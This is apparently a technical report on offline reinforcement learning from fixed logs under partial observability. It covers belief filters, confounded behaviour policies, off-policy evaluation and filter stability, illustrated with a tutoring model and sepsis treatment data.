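# Offline learning from fixed interaction logs and the effects of policy-induced drift

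## Logs, hidden states and beliefs

Offline learning means constructing a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without any new trials. The record, or log, might hold the treatments physicians gave earlier patients, or the conversations between a shop's customers and staff. Most work on the subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline learning as attractive where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible.

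A rule learned in this way is useful only if it acts differently from the people or programs whose actions the log records. When the rule is used, its different actions lead to situations that may be rare in the log or missing from it. This change in the distribution of situations is called policy-induced drift.

Logs also tend to omit the most important information. A medical record lists symptoms and test results but not the disease itself, and a transcript of a lesson does not show what the student understood. Logs often lack a reward too, and hold only human judgements about which of two interactions went better. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) addresses both gaps by bounding the error in a reward that a learner infers from such judgements while estimating the hidden state with an imperfect model. It analyses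 only recorded interactions and leaves to future work the case in which the learned policy acts and produces new ones.

### A tutor that cannot observe understanding

For example, a tutoring program might teach one student who, at each step, is either following the lesson or confused. The program can't observe the student's state directly and registers only a nod or silence. A nod indicates following and silence indicates confusion, and the sign is correct with probability 0.8. The program then either explains the current point again or advances to the next one.

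| | Student follows now | Student is confused now |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a nod | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of following next, after "explain" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability of following next, after "advance" | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Advancing lowers the probability that the student follows at the next step by 0.30, regardless of the student's current state. A program that never advanced would make its student more likely to follow, but it would teach very little.

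Working systems have the same structure on a larger scale. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, built a tutor that splits a question such as "how do tariffs and sanctions work?" into subtopics with prerequisites and decides which to teach next. Each subtopic has a threshold, the number of successful exchanges a student needs to master it. The tutor never observes this threshold, so even a complete record of the conversation leaves some doubt about what the student has mastered. A language model marks each free-form reply as positive or negative, and this mark corresponds to the nod. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), the hidden state includes misconceptions and frustration as well as knowledge.

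### The partially observed decision process

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the partially observed Markov decision process, usually shortened to POMDP. Karl Johan Åström set out the general framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected it to artificial intelligence. In the finite case it has these parts:

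- a set of hidden states $s$ (here, "follows" and "confused"), with a probability for each at the start;
- a set of actions $a$ ("explain" and "advance");
- a set of observations $o$ (a nod and silence);
- a transition table $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- an observation table $\Phi(o \mid s)$, the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$;
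- a reward $r(s, a)$, a number that measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$.

The Markov assumption is that, given the present hidden state and action, earlier events do not affect the probabilities of what comes next. The assumption does not extend to observations, so the tutor learns more from two nods in a row than from one.

The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards discounted. A simple reward for the tutor is one point for advancing while the student follows and zero otherwise. Tio and colleagues give ten points when the student masters the whole topic and subtract a tenth of a point for every step before that, up to a limit of 100 steps.

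A policy that depends only on the latest observation is simpler, but it has to treat all situations that look the same in the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. Some randomness in the robot's choices helps a little, because it can then escape from loops, but to behave effectively it needs to remember earlier actions and observations.

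### Updating a belief

Full histories grow without limit, so a more compact summary is useful. One such summary is the belief $b$, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. In this purely mathematical sense, a belief is a list of numbers that add up to one. The tutor's belief reduces to a single number, the probability that the student follows.

A belief filter computes each new belief from the previous one in two steps. The prediction step accounts for the action $a$, before the next observation arrives:

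$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The Bayes step then reweights this prediction by how well each state accounts for the observation $o$, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Phi(o \mid s')\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{x} \Phi(o \mid x)\,\bar b(x)}.$$

Suppose the tutor starts with a belief of 0.5 that the student follows, explains, and receives a nod. The prediction step gives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65. In the Bayes step, "follows" gets the weight 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 and "confused" gets 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. The new belief is 0.52 / 0.59, or about 0.88. If the student had stayed silent, the weights would have been 0.13 and 0.28, and the belief would have dropped to about 0.32.

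The belief depends on both the action and the sign. If the tutor advances from the same starting point, the prediction is 0.35, and a nod raises the belief only to 0.68. The nod still multiplies the odds of following by four, the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, so the difference comes entirely from the prediction. A filter that ignored the recorded action, or recorded the wrong one, would get the belief wrong even with perfect observation probabilities.

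Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, have both just nodded. The tutor explained to Ana twice, and she nodded each time. It advanced twice with Ben, who was silent the first time and nodded the second.

| | History | Belief after the first sign | Prediction before the last nod | Belief now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | explain, nod, explain, nod | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Ben | advance, silence, advance, nod | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

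The tutor has good reason to think that Ana follows and little idea whether Ben does. Earlier observations matter even when the actions are identical. If Ana had been silent after the first explanation, the tutor's belief that she follows would be 0.85 after the second nod. If advancing earns one point when the student follows, the expected reward for advancing is 0.93 with Ana and 0.55 with Ben. In general, the expected reward under a belief is the average $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$. A reward model that uses only the latest observation must give the two students the same value, a defect that Zolnouri and Cayci call state aliasing. They don't claim that beliefs always do better in practice, since the gain depends on how accurate the beliefs are and on the preference data.

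A belief can change even when every observation is the same. In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a row of four cells. The third cell is a recognisable goal, and the robot is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells change from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After the robot tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so it is now probably at the eastern end.

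The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so given the correct belief, past actions and observations add nothing to a prediction of the present state or to the choice of a good action. The original problem can therefore be treated as an ordinary, fully observed one whose states are beliefs. It is still not easy to solve, because even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes exact beliefs and optimal policies as intractable in general. For a finite model, the filter that computes the belief is manageable, and its computation grows with the length of the history and the square of the number of states.

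A belief gives the true probabilities of the hidden states only when the filter uses the true tables and the true starting distribution, but an offline learner has to estimate its tables. Suppose the tutor estimates that signs match the truth with probability 0.9, when the real figure is 0.8. After one explanation and one nod, its belief is 0.94 instead of the correct 0.88, even though the filter's arithmetic is right.

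### Measuring the distance between beliefs

The measure of such errors is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s} |p(s) - q(s)|.$$

The total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. With two states, it is the difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to following. Ana's and Ben's beliefs are 0.38 apart, and the mistaken belief of 0.94 is 0.06 from the correct one.

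The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences because that sum counts every shift in probability twice, once at the outcome that loses it and once at the outcome that gains it. In a four-state example, Zolnouri and Cayci give two of the hidden states the observation probabilities (0.04, 0.66, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.06, 0.12, 0.32). The absolute differences sum to 1.36, so the distance is 0.68.

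If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action's expected reward under two beliefs also differs by no more than the total variation distance between them. This report uses the half-sum convention for that distance throughout. Some papers, including *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024), leave out the factor of one half, which doubles the values, so their bounds must be halved before comparison with those here.

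### What a log contains

In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), each log entry consists of an observation, the action that followed, the reward and the next observation, and any person or system may have chosen the actions. The rule used to choose them is the behaviour policy, which may be a mixture of several people's habits. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows this policy to be unknown and to depend on everything earlier in the interaction. A human tutor who explains after any silence and advances only after two nods in a row follows such a policy.

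The logs never contain the hidden state. In *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026), for example, the learner has only trajectories from the behaviour policy. Rewards may be missing too. Zolnouri and Cayci work with pairs of histories and a preference label that marks the better one. The logged actions are normally assumed to be accurate, and the filter treats them as given, but this assumption can fail. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) study logs that contain only noisy proxies for the true actions, and warn that existing methods then give biased conclusions.

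### Learning offline and learning by interaction

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three settings. An online learner acts, updates its policy from the results, and acts again with the new policy. An off-policy learner also reuses data from its earlier policies, but it keeps collecting new data. An offline learner trains on a dataset collected once and does not interact with the environment until training is over. The terms "off-policy" and "offline" are easy to confuse, but a method that can reuse old data may still need new data. Levine and colleagues note that many common off-policy methods fail when trained only on the log.

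Tio and colleagues trained their tutor's policy interactively, using simulated students with randomly drawn thresholds instead of people. The tutor's real users arrive with no prior record. This kind of simulation needs a model of how students respond, which Tio and colleagues wrote by hand. Where no such model is available and live practice is impractical, the policy has to be learned from the log. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a purely interactive approach needs a new dataset every time the policy changes.

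To improve on the human tutor, an offline learner must estimate what would have happened if the tutor had advanced at a point where the log records "explain". An interactive learner could advance and observe the result, but an offline learner can only look for similar moments in the log when somebody did advance. If there are none, the estimate rests on the model's assumptions. Coverage is how well the log represents the situations and actions that the new policy will produce. If the log never reaches the rewarding situations, the learner may have no way to discover them. Levine and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that the log does reach them.

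The policy is learned offline but earns its reward later in a closed loop, where its actions affect the observations on which its later actions depend. If the tutor advances too early, the student is more likely to be confused and silent, and that silence affects what the tutor does next. The log was also recorded in a closed loop, with the behaviour policy choosing the actions. The loop is open for the learner because the log is already fixed, and nothing the learner concludes about Ben can change whether he nodded.

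The learner uses the log to estimate a model, which consists of transition and observation tables. A belief filter uses this model to convert each recorded history into a sequence of beliefs. The learner then estimates the reward from the beliefs and preference labels, and uses that estimate to choose a policy, which produces new histories when it acts. Errors in the tables distort the beliefs, which in turn bias the reward estimate. Zolnouri and Cayci trace the error as far as the reward estimate, on histories that the behaviour policy has already fixed. Once the learned policy acts, it influences which histories occur, and therefore which beliefs the filter has to get right.

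## Why the logged actions are treated as given

A belief filter uses each recorded action to predict the next hidden state, but it does not model why someone chose that action. This omission is harmless if the choice depended only on information in the log. If a teacher reacted to something the log lacks, such as a student's puzzled face, the omission distorts both the beliefs and the estimated tables.

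### The likelihood of a logged session

The logger is the person or program that chose the recorded actions. At step $k$ of a session the logger takes action $a_k$, the hidden state changes from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$, and the observation $o_{k+1}$ arrives. Let $h_k$ be the history before that action, $\pi_b(a_k \mid h_k)$ the probability that the behaviour policy gives to the action, and $\nu_0$ the distribution of the first hidden state. A session of $T$ steps, hidden states included, then has the probability

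$$\nu_0(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T-1} \pi_b(a_k \mid h_k)\; P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)\; \Phi(o_{k+1} \mid s_{k+1}).$$

The log lacks the hidden states, so the learner has to sum this expression over every possible sequence of them. The behaviour policy's factors contain no hidden state and therefore come out of the sum:

$$\Big[\prod_{k=0}^{T-1} \pi_b(a_k \mid h_k)\Big] \times \Big[\sum_{s_0,\dots,s_T} \nu_0(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T-1} P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)\,\Phi(o_{k+1} \mid s_{k+1})\Big].$$

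Maximum likelihood estimation picks the tables that make the recorded sessions most probable. The first bracket has the same value whichever tables the learner tries, so it can't affect the choice. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) drops that bracket's factors for this reason, in a setting where the behaviour policy depends only on the latest observation.

In the tutoring example, take the session "explain, nod, advance, silence", starting from a belief of 0.5. The second bracket comes to 0.308 with the true tables and to 0.318 with tables that put the reliability of the signs at 0.9 instead of 0.8. If the logger always explains first and advances after a nod with probability 0.9, the full likelihoods are 0.277 and 0.287. The wrong tables lead by about 3.5 per cent either way. (A single session can easily favour the wrong tables, but a long log would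 not.)

The argument also assumes that the behaviour policy shares no parameters with the model. In *Explaining by Imitating* (2023), the two do share parameters. The paper models each action as a response to the belief that the decision-maker would compute from the transition and observation tables. The actions therefore carry information about those tables, so the action factors stay in the likelihood.

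Dropping such factors loses information but doesn't bias the result. *Ignorability for general longitudinal data* gives an argument by Peter Diggle, which replaces the shared parameters with two separate sets, one for the actions and one for the model. The larger model still contains the truth, so estimates from the model's part alone approach the true values as data accumulate, though less efficiently. Keeping the factors may be riskier, since a teacher whose beliefs don't follow the assumed tables would bias the estimates.

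### Beliefs that do not depend on the policy

The factor $\pi_b(a_k \mid h_k)$ also cancels in the belief filter, because a belief is a ratio of probabilities and the factor multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

Kara and Yüksel explain in a remark why the filter still needs the actions. Under a known deterministic policy, the observations determine every action, so a filter could in principle work from the observations alone, but its belief would depend on the policy. Conditioning on the past actions as well makes the belief the same for every policy.

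For example, suppose a session opened with an explanation and produced two nods, but the log omits the second action. The belief after the second nod is 0.93 if the tutor always explains and 0.78 if the tutor advances after every nod. If the log includes the second action, the learner can compute the belief without knowing which rule the tutor followed.

The policy still determines how often each history occurs. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) finds a similar division in a related problem, where sensors sometimes return no reading. If the chance of a missing reading doesn't depend on the missing value, it cancels out of the belief update. But planning also requires the probability of each possible next belief, and the chance of a missing reading doesn't cancel out of that calculation.

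### Two models on one recorded history

Zolnouri and Cayci treat the action sequence as observed and leave the behaviour policy out of their likelihood. This likelihood is the second bracket above, before the sum over hidden states. They then run the belief filter twice over the same recorded actions and observations, once with the learned tables and once with the true ones, and bound the distance between the two beliefs.

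Treating the logged actions as given suits the problem of learning a reward from a log, because each interaction happened only once and the human label applies to that one history. For example, the tutor's mistaken belief of 0.94 and the correct value of 0.88 refer to the same nod.

Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge this restriction as a limitation, but describe the common logged history as the relevant case for learning from human feedback on a fixed dataset. That justifies the restriction for the reward estimate but not for the policy built on it, because two models can lead a program to take different actions. For example, a tutor that advances whenever its belief exceeds 0.9 may pass that threshold with the wrong tables but not with the right ones, in which case it would explain instead. The two histories then differ, and the bound no longer applies to comparisons between the models.

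### Fixing an action and conditioning on it

The filter theorem in the same paper holds an action sequence fixed and averages over the observations that the true model would generate under it. In causal terms, this is an intervention, because the actions happen regardless of what the student does. The logger, however, chose most of the logged actions in response to the student.

If the tutor explains from a belief of 0.5, a nod has probability 0.59. When the tutor has already decided to advance next, the second action gives no information about the sign, so the probability stays at 0.59. Suppose instead that the logger advances with probability 0.9 after a nod and 0.1 after silence. A nod followed by "advance" then has probability 0.59 × 0.9 = 0.531, and silence followed by "advance" has probability 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.041. Among logged sessions with the actions "explain, advance", the share with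 a nod is 0.531 / 0.572, or about 0.93.

This doesn't change the belief in any single session, because the filter already has the sign, but it does change averages over sessions. A filter with the reliability of the signs set to 0.9 has an error of 0.06 after a nod and 0.15 after silence, so its average error depends on how common nods are in the sessions.

| Sessions that begin with "explain" | Share with a nod | Average error in the belief |
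|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 0.59 | 0.097 |
| Logger then advanced | 0.93 | 0.068 |
| Logger then explained again | 0.14 | 0.134 |

The logger had not yet reacted when the first sign arrived, so the average over all sessions equals the average for a fixed action. The same reasoning works at every later step because, given the history and the action just taken, the next observation has the distribution that the model assigns to it. A bound proved one step at a time can therefore cover a logger who reacts to recorded signs. A bound for a fixed sequence of actions doesn't carry over to the sessions in which that sequence happened to occur, because selecting sessions by their later actions also selects them by their earlier observations.

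### Sequential ignorability

All of this assumes that the behaviour policy had no access to relevant information outside the log. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, state this condition in terms of potential outcomes, the states and rewards that would follow each possible sequence of actions. The log can contain only the outcomes of the actions taken. The condition, called sequential ignorability, holds if the behaviour policy's choice at every step is independent of all future potential outcomes, given the recorded history. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* lists other names for it, including sequential randomization and no unmeasured confounding.

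A program that chooses actions using only recorded signs and a random number generator satisfies sequential ignorability by construction. It might still violate positivity, a separate condition which requires that every admissible action have some chance of occurring after every history. For example, a tutor that always advances after a nod satisfies sequential ignorability, but its log contains no evidence about the effect of explaining after a nod.

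The condition doesn't require the log to be complete. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2014) describes two situations in which unrecorded variables can be harmless, either because they affect the actions only as random noise would or because they have no influence on later observed variables. For example, if a teacher advances faster when in a hurry, the unrecorded hurry causes no bias as long as it has no other effect on the student. An unrecorded puzzled look that makes the teacher slow down does cause bias, because the student's confusion also affects later performance.

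Real logs may not meet the condition. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that researchers generally assume they do. Namkoong and colleagues think the condition almost always fails in observational data with an unknown behaviour policy. Clinicians, for example, respond to how a patient looks and what they hear in conversation, and medical records usually omit both. Even automated systems at technology companies use features that are not logged.

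### A teacher who can see confusion

Suppose a human teacher can tell whether a student follows the lesson. The teacher advances with probability 0.9 if the student follows and 0.2 if not, and otherwise explains. If half the students follow, there is a 0.45 chance that the student follows and the teacher advances, and a 0.10 chance that the student is confused and the teacher advances. Seeing "advance" in the log should therefore raise the belief that the student follows from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. Seeing "explain" should lower it to about 0.11. The standard filter leaves it at 0.5 in both cases because it drops the probability of the teacher's action given the student's state.

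The estimated tables are also damaged. The comparison below shows what the log would contain if the logger chose actions by coin toss and what it contains when the teacher chooses them.

| Logger | Action | Follows now | Follows next | Next sign is a nod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Explain | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Coin toss | Advance | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Seeing teacher | Explain | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
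| Seeing teacher | Advance | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Advancing lowers the chance of a nod by 18 percentage points, but in the teacher's log the difference is only 5 points because the teacher mostly advanced with students who were doing well. A learner that treated the logged difference as the effect of advancing would conclude that advancing does little harm, and a larger log would make it more certain of that conclusion. This distortion is called confounding, and the unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome is called the confounder.

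Multiplying the belief by the teacher's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, before each prediction would correct the filter for these sessions. But the corrected filter would be wrong once the program chose the actions, because the program can't observe the student's state, so its decision to advance is no evidence that the student follows. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses a setting with the same mismatch, in which the earlier decision-maker may have used the missing variable but the new policy has to rely on the recorded context alone.

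In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the difference with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the expert's records contains a prize. A program trained to predict those records will predict a prize with certainty after opening a box at random, even though the actual chance is one half.

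If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation, the two ways of treating the action are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention. The first formula is correct if somebody who knew $\theta$ chose the action, and the second if a program chose it without knowing $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues point out that control engineers get the second formula automatically, because they treat an action as an index that selects a probability distribution and not as a random event. The belief filter uses the same convention. This is correct when a program acts on its own beliefs or when the logger had only the recorded history, but it discards evidence when the logger knew more.

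Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, work out what a learner can estimate from such a log when the confounder is an unrecorded context $z$. For a recorded state $x$ and action $u$, the log reveals only the average

$$\sum_z p(x' \mid x, z, u)\, p(z \mid x, u).$$

The weights $p(z \mid x, u)$ depend on how the logger chose actions, just as the 0.82 and 0.11 do in the tutoring log. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct the expected reward using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the missing one, but they keep the averaged transitions. In the tutoring example, a model with averaged transitions would still predict nods 47 and 52 per cent of the time, so a planner using it would underestimate how much advancing affects the student.

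### Using two signs of the same hidden state

*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) shows that the value of a new policy can sometimes be determined from a log even though the policy that produced the log saw the hidden state. The paper uses traffic footage to illustrate the danger of ignoring that state. If alert drivers drive faster and have fewer accidents, and the camera can't show who is tired, a naive analysis will rate fast driving as safe.

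Their solution needs two separate signs of the hidden state. Suppose that the tutoring log also holds a short written answer, which is right with probability 0.8 if the student follows and 0.2 if not. Given the student's state, the answer is independent of the nod and of the teacher's choice. Among the cases in which the teacher advanced, the figures are:

| Written answer | Nodding at the time | Nodding at the next step |
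|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.8% | 49.1% |
| Wrong | 51.8% | 41.5% |

Both columns rise linearly with the share of students who follow, so the second also rises linearly with the first, by 0.3 of a point for each point. Across the whole log, including the cases where the teacher explained, 50 per cent of students are nodding at the time. Lowering the first figure from 76.8 to 50 per cent lowers the second from 49.1 to 41 per cent, which is the true result of advancing. The learner recovers this result without seeing the hidden state or knowing the teacher's rule.

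With more states, the line becomes a matrix, and dividing by the slope becomes inverting the matrix. In their theorem, Tennenholtz and colleagues use observations from successive steps as the two signs. For each action, they build a table of the probabilities of the current observation given the previous one, invert it, and multiply the results along the session. This gives the reward the new policy would earn, provided the policy depends only on observed history.

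The method replaces sequential ignorability with other assumptions. It requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and one extra observation from before the first decision. The tables must also be invertible, so the previous observation has to carry information about the current state. If the hidden state were drawn independently at every step, the previous observation would carry no such information and the method would fail.

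Barely invertible matrices are also a problem, because they turn small sampling errors into large errors in the answer. To reduce this problem, Tennenholtz and colleagues propose a second model that separates the observed part of the state from the unobserved part. The matrices then need to be only as large as the number of unobserved states.

They tested this second version on simulated medical data in which a doctor's mood and impression of the patient influenced both treatment and reward. They compared it with importance sampling, a standard method that reweights logged rewards to match the new policy. In a typical environment, the proposed estimate stayed accurate, while the error of importance sampling grew with the strength of the confounding. When that strength exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, importance sampling wrongly ranked the new policy above the doctor's.

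They also searched for unfavourable cases. In one, near-singular matrices made their estimate erratic, and in another, importance sampling was unbiased despite the confounding. Each environment supplied ten million sessions of only four steps, with a few binary variables. Few real logs are so large relative to the problem, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the theory than for everyday use. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses the same evaluation problem, again with a logging policy that uses the hidden state.

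### Limiting how much the logger could have known

Without a second sign, a learner can still examine how wrong the usual estimate might be. Namkoong and colleagues assume a limit $\Gamma$ on the influence of the unrecorded variable. For any two cases with the same recorded history, the odds that the logger chooses one action over another may differ by a factor of at most $\Gamma$, whatever the unrecorded variable is in each case. A value of 1 means no confounding. For the seeing teacher, the odds of advancing are 9 to 1 with a student who follows and 1 to 4 with a confused one, so $\Gamma$ is 36.

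Even a small $\Gamma$ can cause a large error in the estimate if it applies to every decision. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a case will turn out well, and the actions have no effect. With $\Gamma = 2$, the logger chooses action 1 59 per cent of the time in good cases and 41 per cent in bad ones. After ten decisions, a run of ten 1s is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely in a good case as in a bad one. The standard estimate of the success rate for a policy that always chooses action 1 is then 97 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent, and collecting more sessions does not reduce the error.

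Namkoong and colleagues therefore give useful bounds only for confounding in a single decision at a known step. Their motivating case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first decision about antibiotics may depend on other, unrecorded illnesses, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. A simple lower bound for positive rewards divides the usual estimate by $\Gamma$, but is often too pessimistic to be useful.

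Their tighter bound comes from a modified regression. It predicts the outcome from the recorded history at the confounded step, and gives errors $\Gamma$ times as much weight when the outcome falls below the prediction. This lowers the prediction to a pessimistic value that is still compatible with the assumed limit. The method also requires the behaviour policy to take each relevant action often enough.

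In a sepsis simulator, Namkoong and colleagues compared a policy that gives antibiotics at the start with one that does not, using data generated with $\Gamma = 5$. The tighter bounds distinguished the two policies up to an assumed $\Gamma$ of 5.6, and the simple bounds only up to 1.75. An analyst who trusted the limit of 5 could thus have chosen correctly with the tighter bounds but not with the simple ones. Because that limit can't be determined from the log, Namkoong and colleagues advise setting it with expert knowledge, for instance by consulting the doctors who make the decisions. They also found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps, even in simulation.

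### When the recorded action is wrong

A log can also misrecord actions. A nurse may chart a drug late, or a system may store the order instead of the treatment the patient received. If the tutoring logger chose actions by coin toss and a tenth of them were mislabelled, the gap in nods between explaining and advancing would shrink from 18 points to about 14. With three tenths mislabelled, it would shrink to about 7.

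Bian and colleagues estimate a policy's value from such logs by treating the true action as a hidden variable. The recorded label is a noisy sign of that action, and so are the reward and the next state, because both depend on it. Their algorithm computes the probability of each possible true action from the label, reward and next state, then refits the models of behaviour, recording, rewards and transitions with those probabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps in turn.

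The assumptions are these:

- the true action affects the label, the reward and the next state;
- given the current state and the true action, those three are independent of one another;
- the label is more informative than a random guess;
- the logger takes every action that the new policy would take in the same state.

The method also assumes that the log records the full state and that the true action depends on nothing else relevant, so it would not correct the log of the seeing teacher. The independence assumption can fail too, for example if staff make more charting errors when a patient is about to deteriorate for reasons outside the recorded state.

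In simulations with 50 sessions of 50 steps, Bian and colleagues mislabelled 5 to 30 per cent of the actions. In two of the three environments, the error of standard methods grew with the mislabelling rate. In the third, a pole-balancing task, their error changed little, but the new estimator was still more accurate. The new estimator's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value in 91 to 98 per cent of runs.

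They then applied it to 500 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, each with 20 decisions about intravenous fluids. The outcome is a discounted total of organ-failure scores, so lower is better.

| Policy | Standard estimate | Estimate allowing for hidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluids | 66.3 | 62.1 |
| Give fluids when the organ-failure score is 3 or more | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| Never give fluids | 67.2 | 68.6 |

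The standard method can't distinguish the three policies because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The new method rates "always give fluids" clearly above the other two. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which analysis is right. The comparison also assumes that the 46 recorded variables capture everything that guided the doctors. Namkoong and colleagues doubted such an assumption because sepsis patients can have unrecorded illnesses.

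## How a belief filter forgets its errors

A belief filter can start from the wrong belief or use the wrong transition and observation tables. A wrong starting belief is a single error that later observations can remove, but wrong tables add a new error at every step, so at best old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive.

Both kinds of error can occur in the tutoring example. Suppose half the students follow at the start and the tutor explains at every step. One filter has the right tables but starts from a belief of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Another starts correctly at 0.5 but assumes signs are right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. The table shows each filter's total variation distance from the correct belief, averaged over the signs students would actually give.

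| Signs received | Error from the wrong start | Error from the wrong observation table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.090 |

After three signs, the first filter is almost right, while the second has settled at an error of about 0.09. Filter stability means that the effect of a filter's earlier errors fades as new observations arrive. This removes the effect of a wrong start, but when the model is wrong, it only stops the errors from accumulating.

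### Overlap coefficients

Forgetting depends partly on the hidden state itself. If students who follow now and students who are confused now have similar prospects for the next step, a mistake about the present does little harm to the next prediction. The overlap coefficient, also known as the Dobrushin coefficient, measures this similarity. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) gives the recipe for a finite table: take two rows, add up the smaller entry in each column, and find the pair of rows for which this sum is lowest. For the transition and observation tables, the coefficients are

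$$\kappa_P = \min_{a,s,s'} \sum_{x} \min\{P(x \mid s,a),\, P(x \mid s',a)\}, \qquad \kappa_\Phi = \min_{s,s'} \sum_{o} \min\{\Phi(o \mid s),\, \Phi(o \mid s')\}.$$

Each coefficient equals one minus the largest total variation distance between two rows. It is 1 when all rows are identical and 0 when some two rows have no outcome in common.

When the tutor explains, a student who follows now has probabilities (0.8, 0.2) of following and being confused next, and a confused student has (0.5, 0.5). The smaller probabilities for each next state are 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. The rows for "advance" give the same total, so $\kappa_P$ is 0.7. The observation rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.4. A high $\kappa_P$ means that the current state soon has little effect on later states, and a high $\kappa_\Phi$ means that the signs give little information about the state.

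### How fast a wrong start fades

McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, combined the two coefficients into one condition. Take two filters with the same, correct tables, one with the true starting distribution and one with a false one. At each step, the expected distance between them shrinks at least by the factor

$$(1-\kappa_P)(2-\kappa_\Phi),$$

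provided this number is below 1. For the tutor it is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48, so the expected distance at least halves with every sign.

The factor $1-\kappa_P$ comes from the prediction step, which never moves two beliefs farther apart. The factor $2-\kappa_\Phi$ bounds how much the Bayes step can increase their distance, averaged over observations. Multiplying by the observation probabilities contributes at most the distance before this step. Each filter then divides by the total probability it gives the observation, and the difference between these totals contributes at most $1-\kappa_\Phi$ times that distance. Adding the two contributions gives the factor $2-\kappa_\Phi$.

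Here are the filters that started at 0.5 and 0.9, where 0.5 is correct and the tutor explains:

| | Started at 0.5 | Started at 0.9 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| After the prediction step | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| After a nod | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| After silence | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

A nod has probability 0.59, so the expected distance is about 0.09. McDonald and Yüksel's bound is 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.19, about twice as much.

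The theorem requires the false starting distribution to give some probability to every state that is really possible. A filter that rules out the true state at the start may later receive an observation that has zero probability under its belief, and the Bayes step would then divide by zero.

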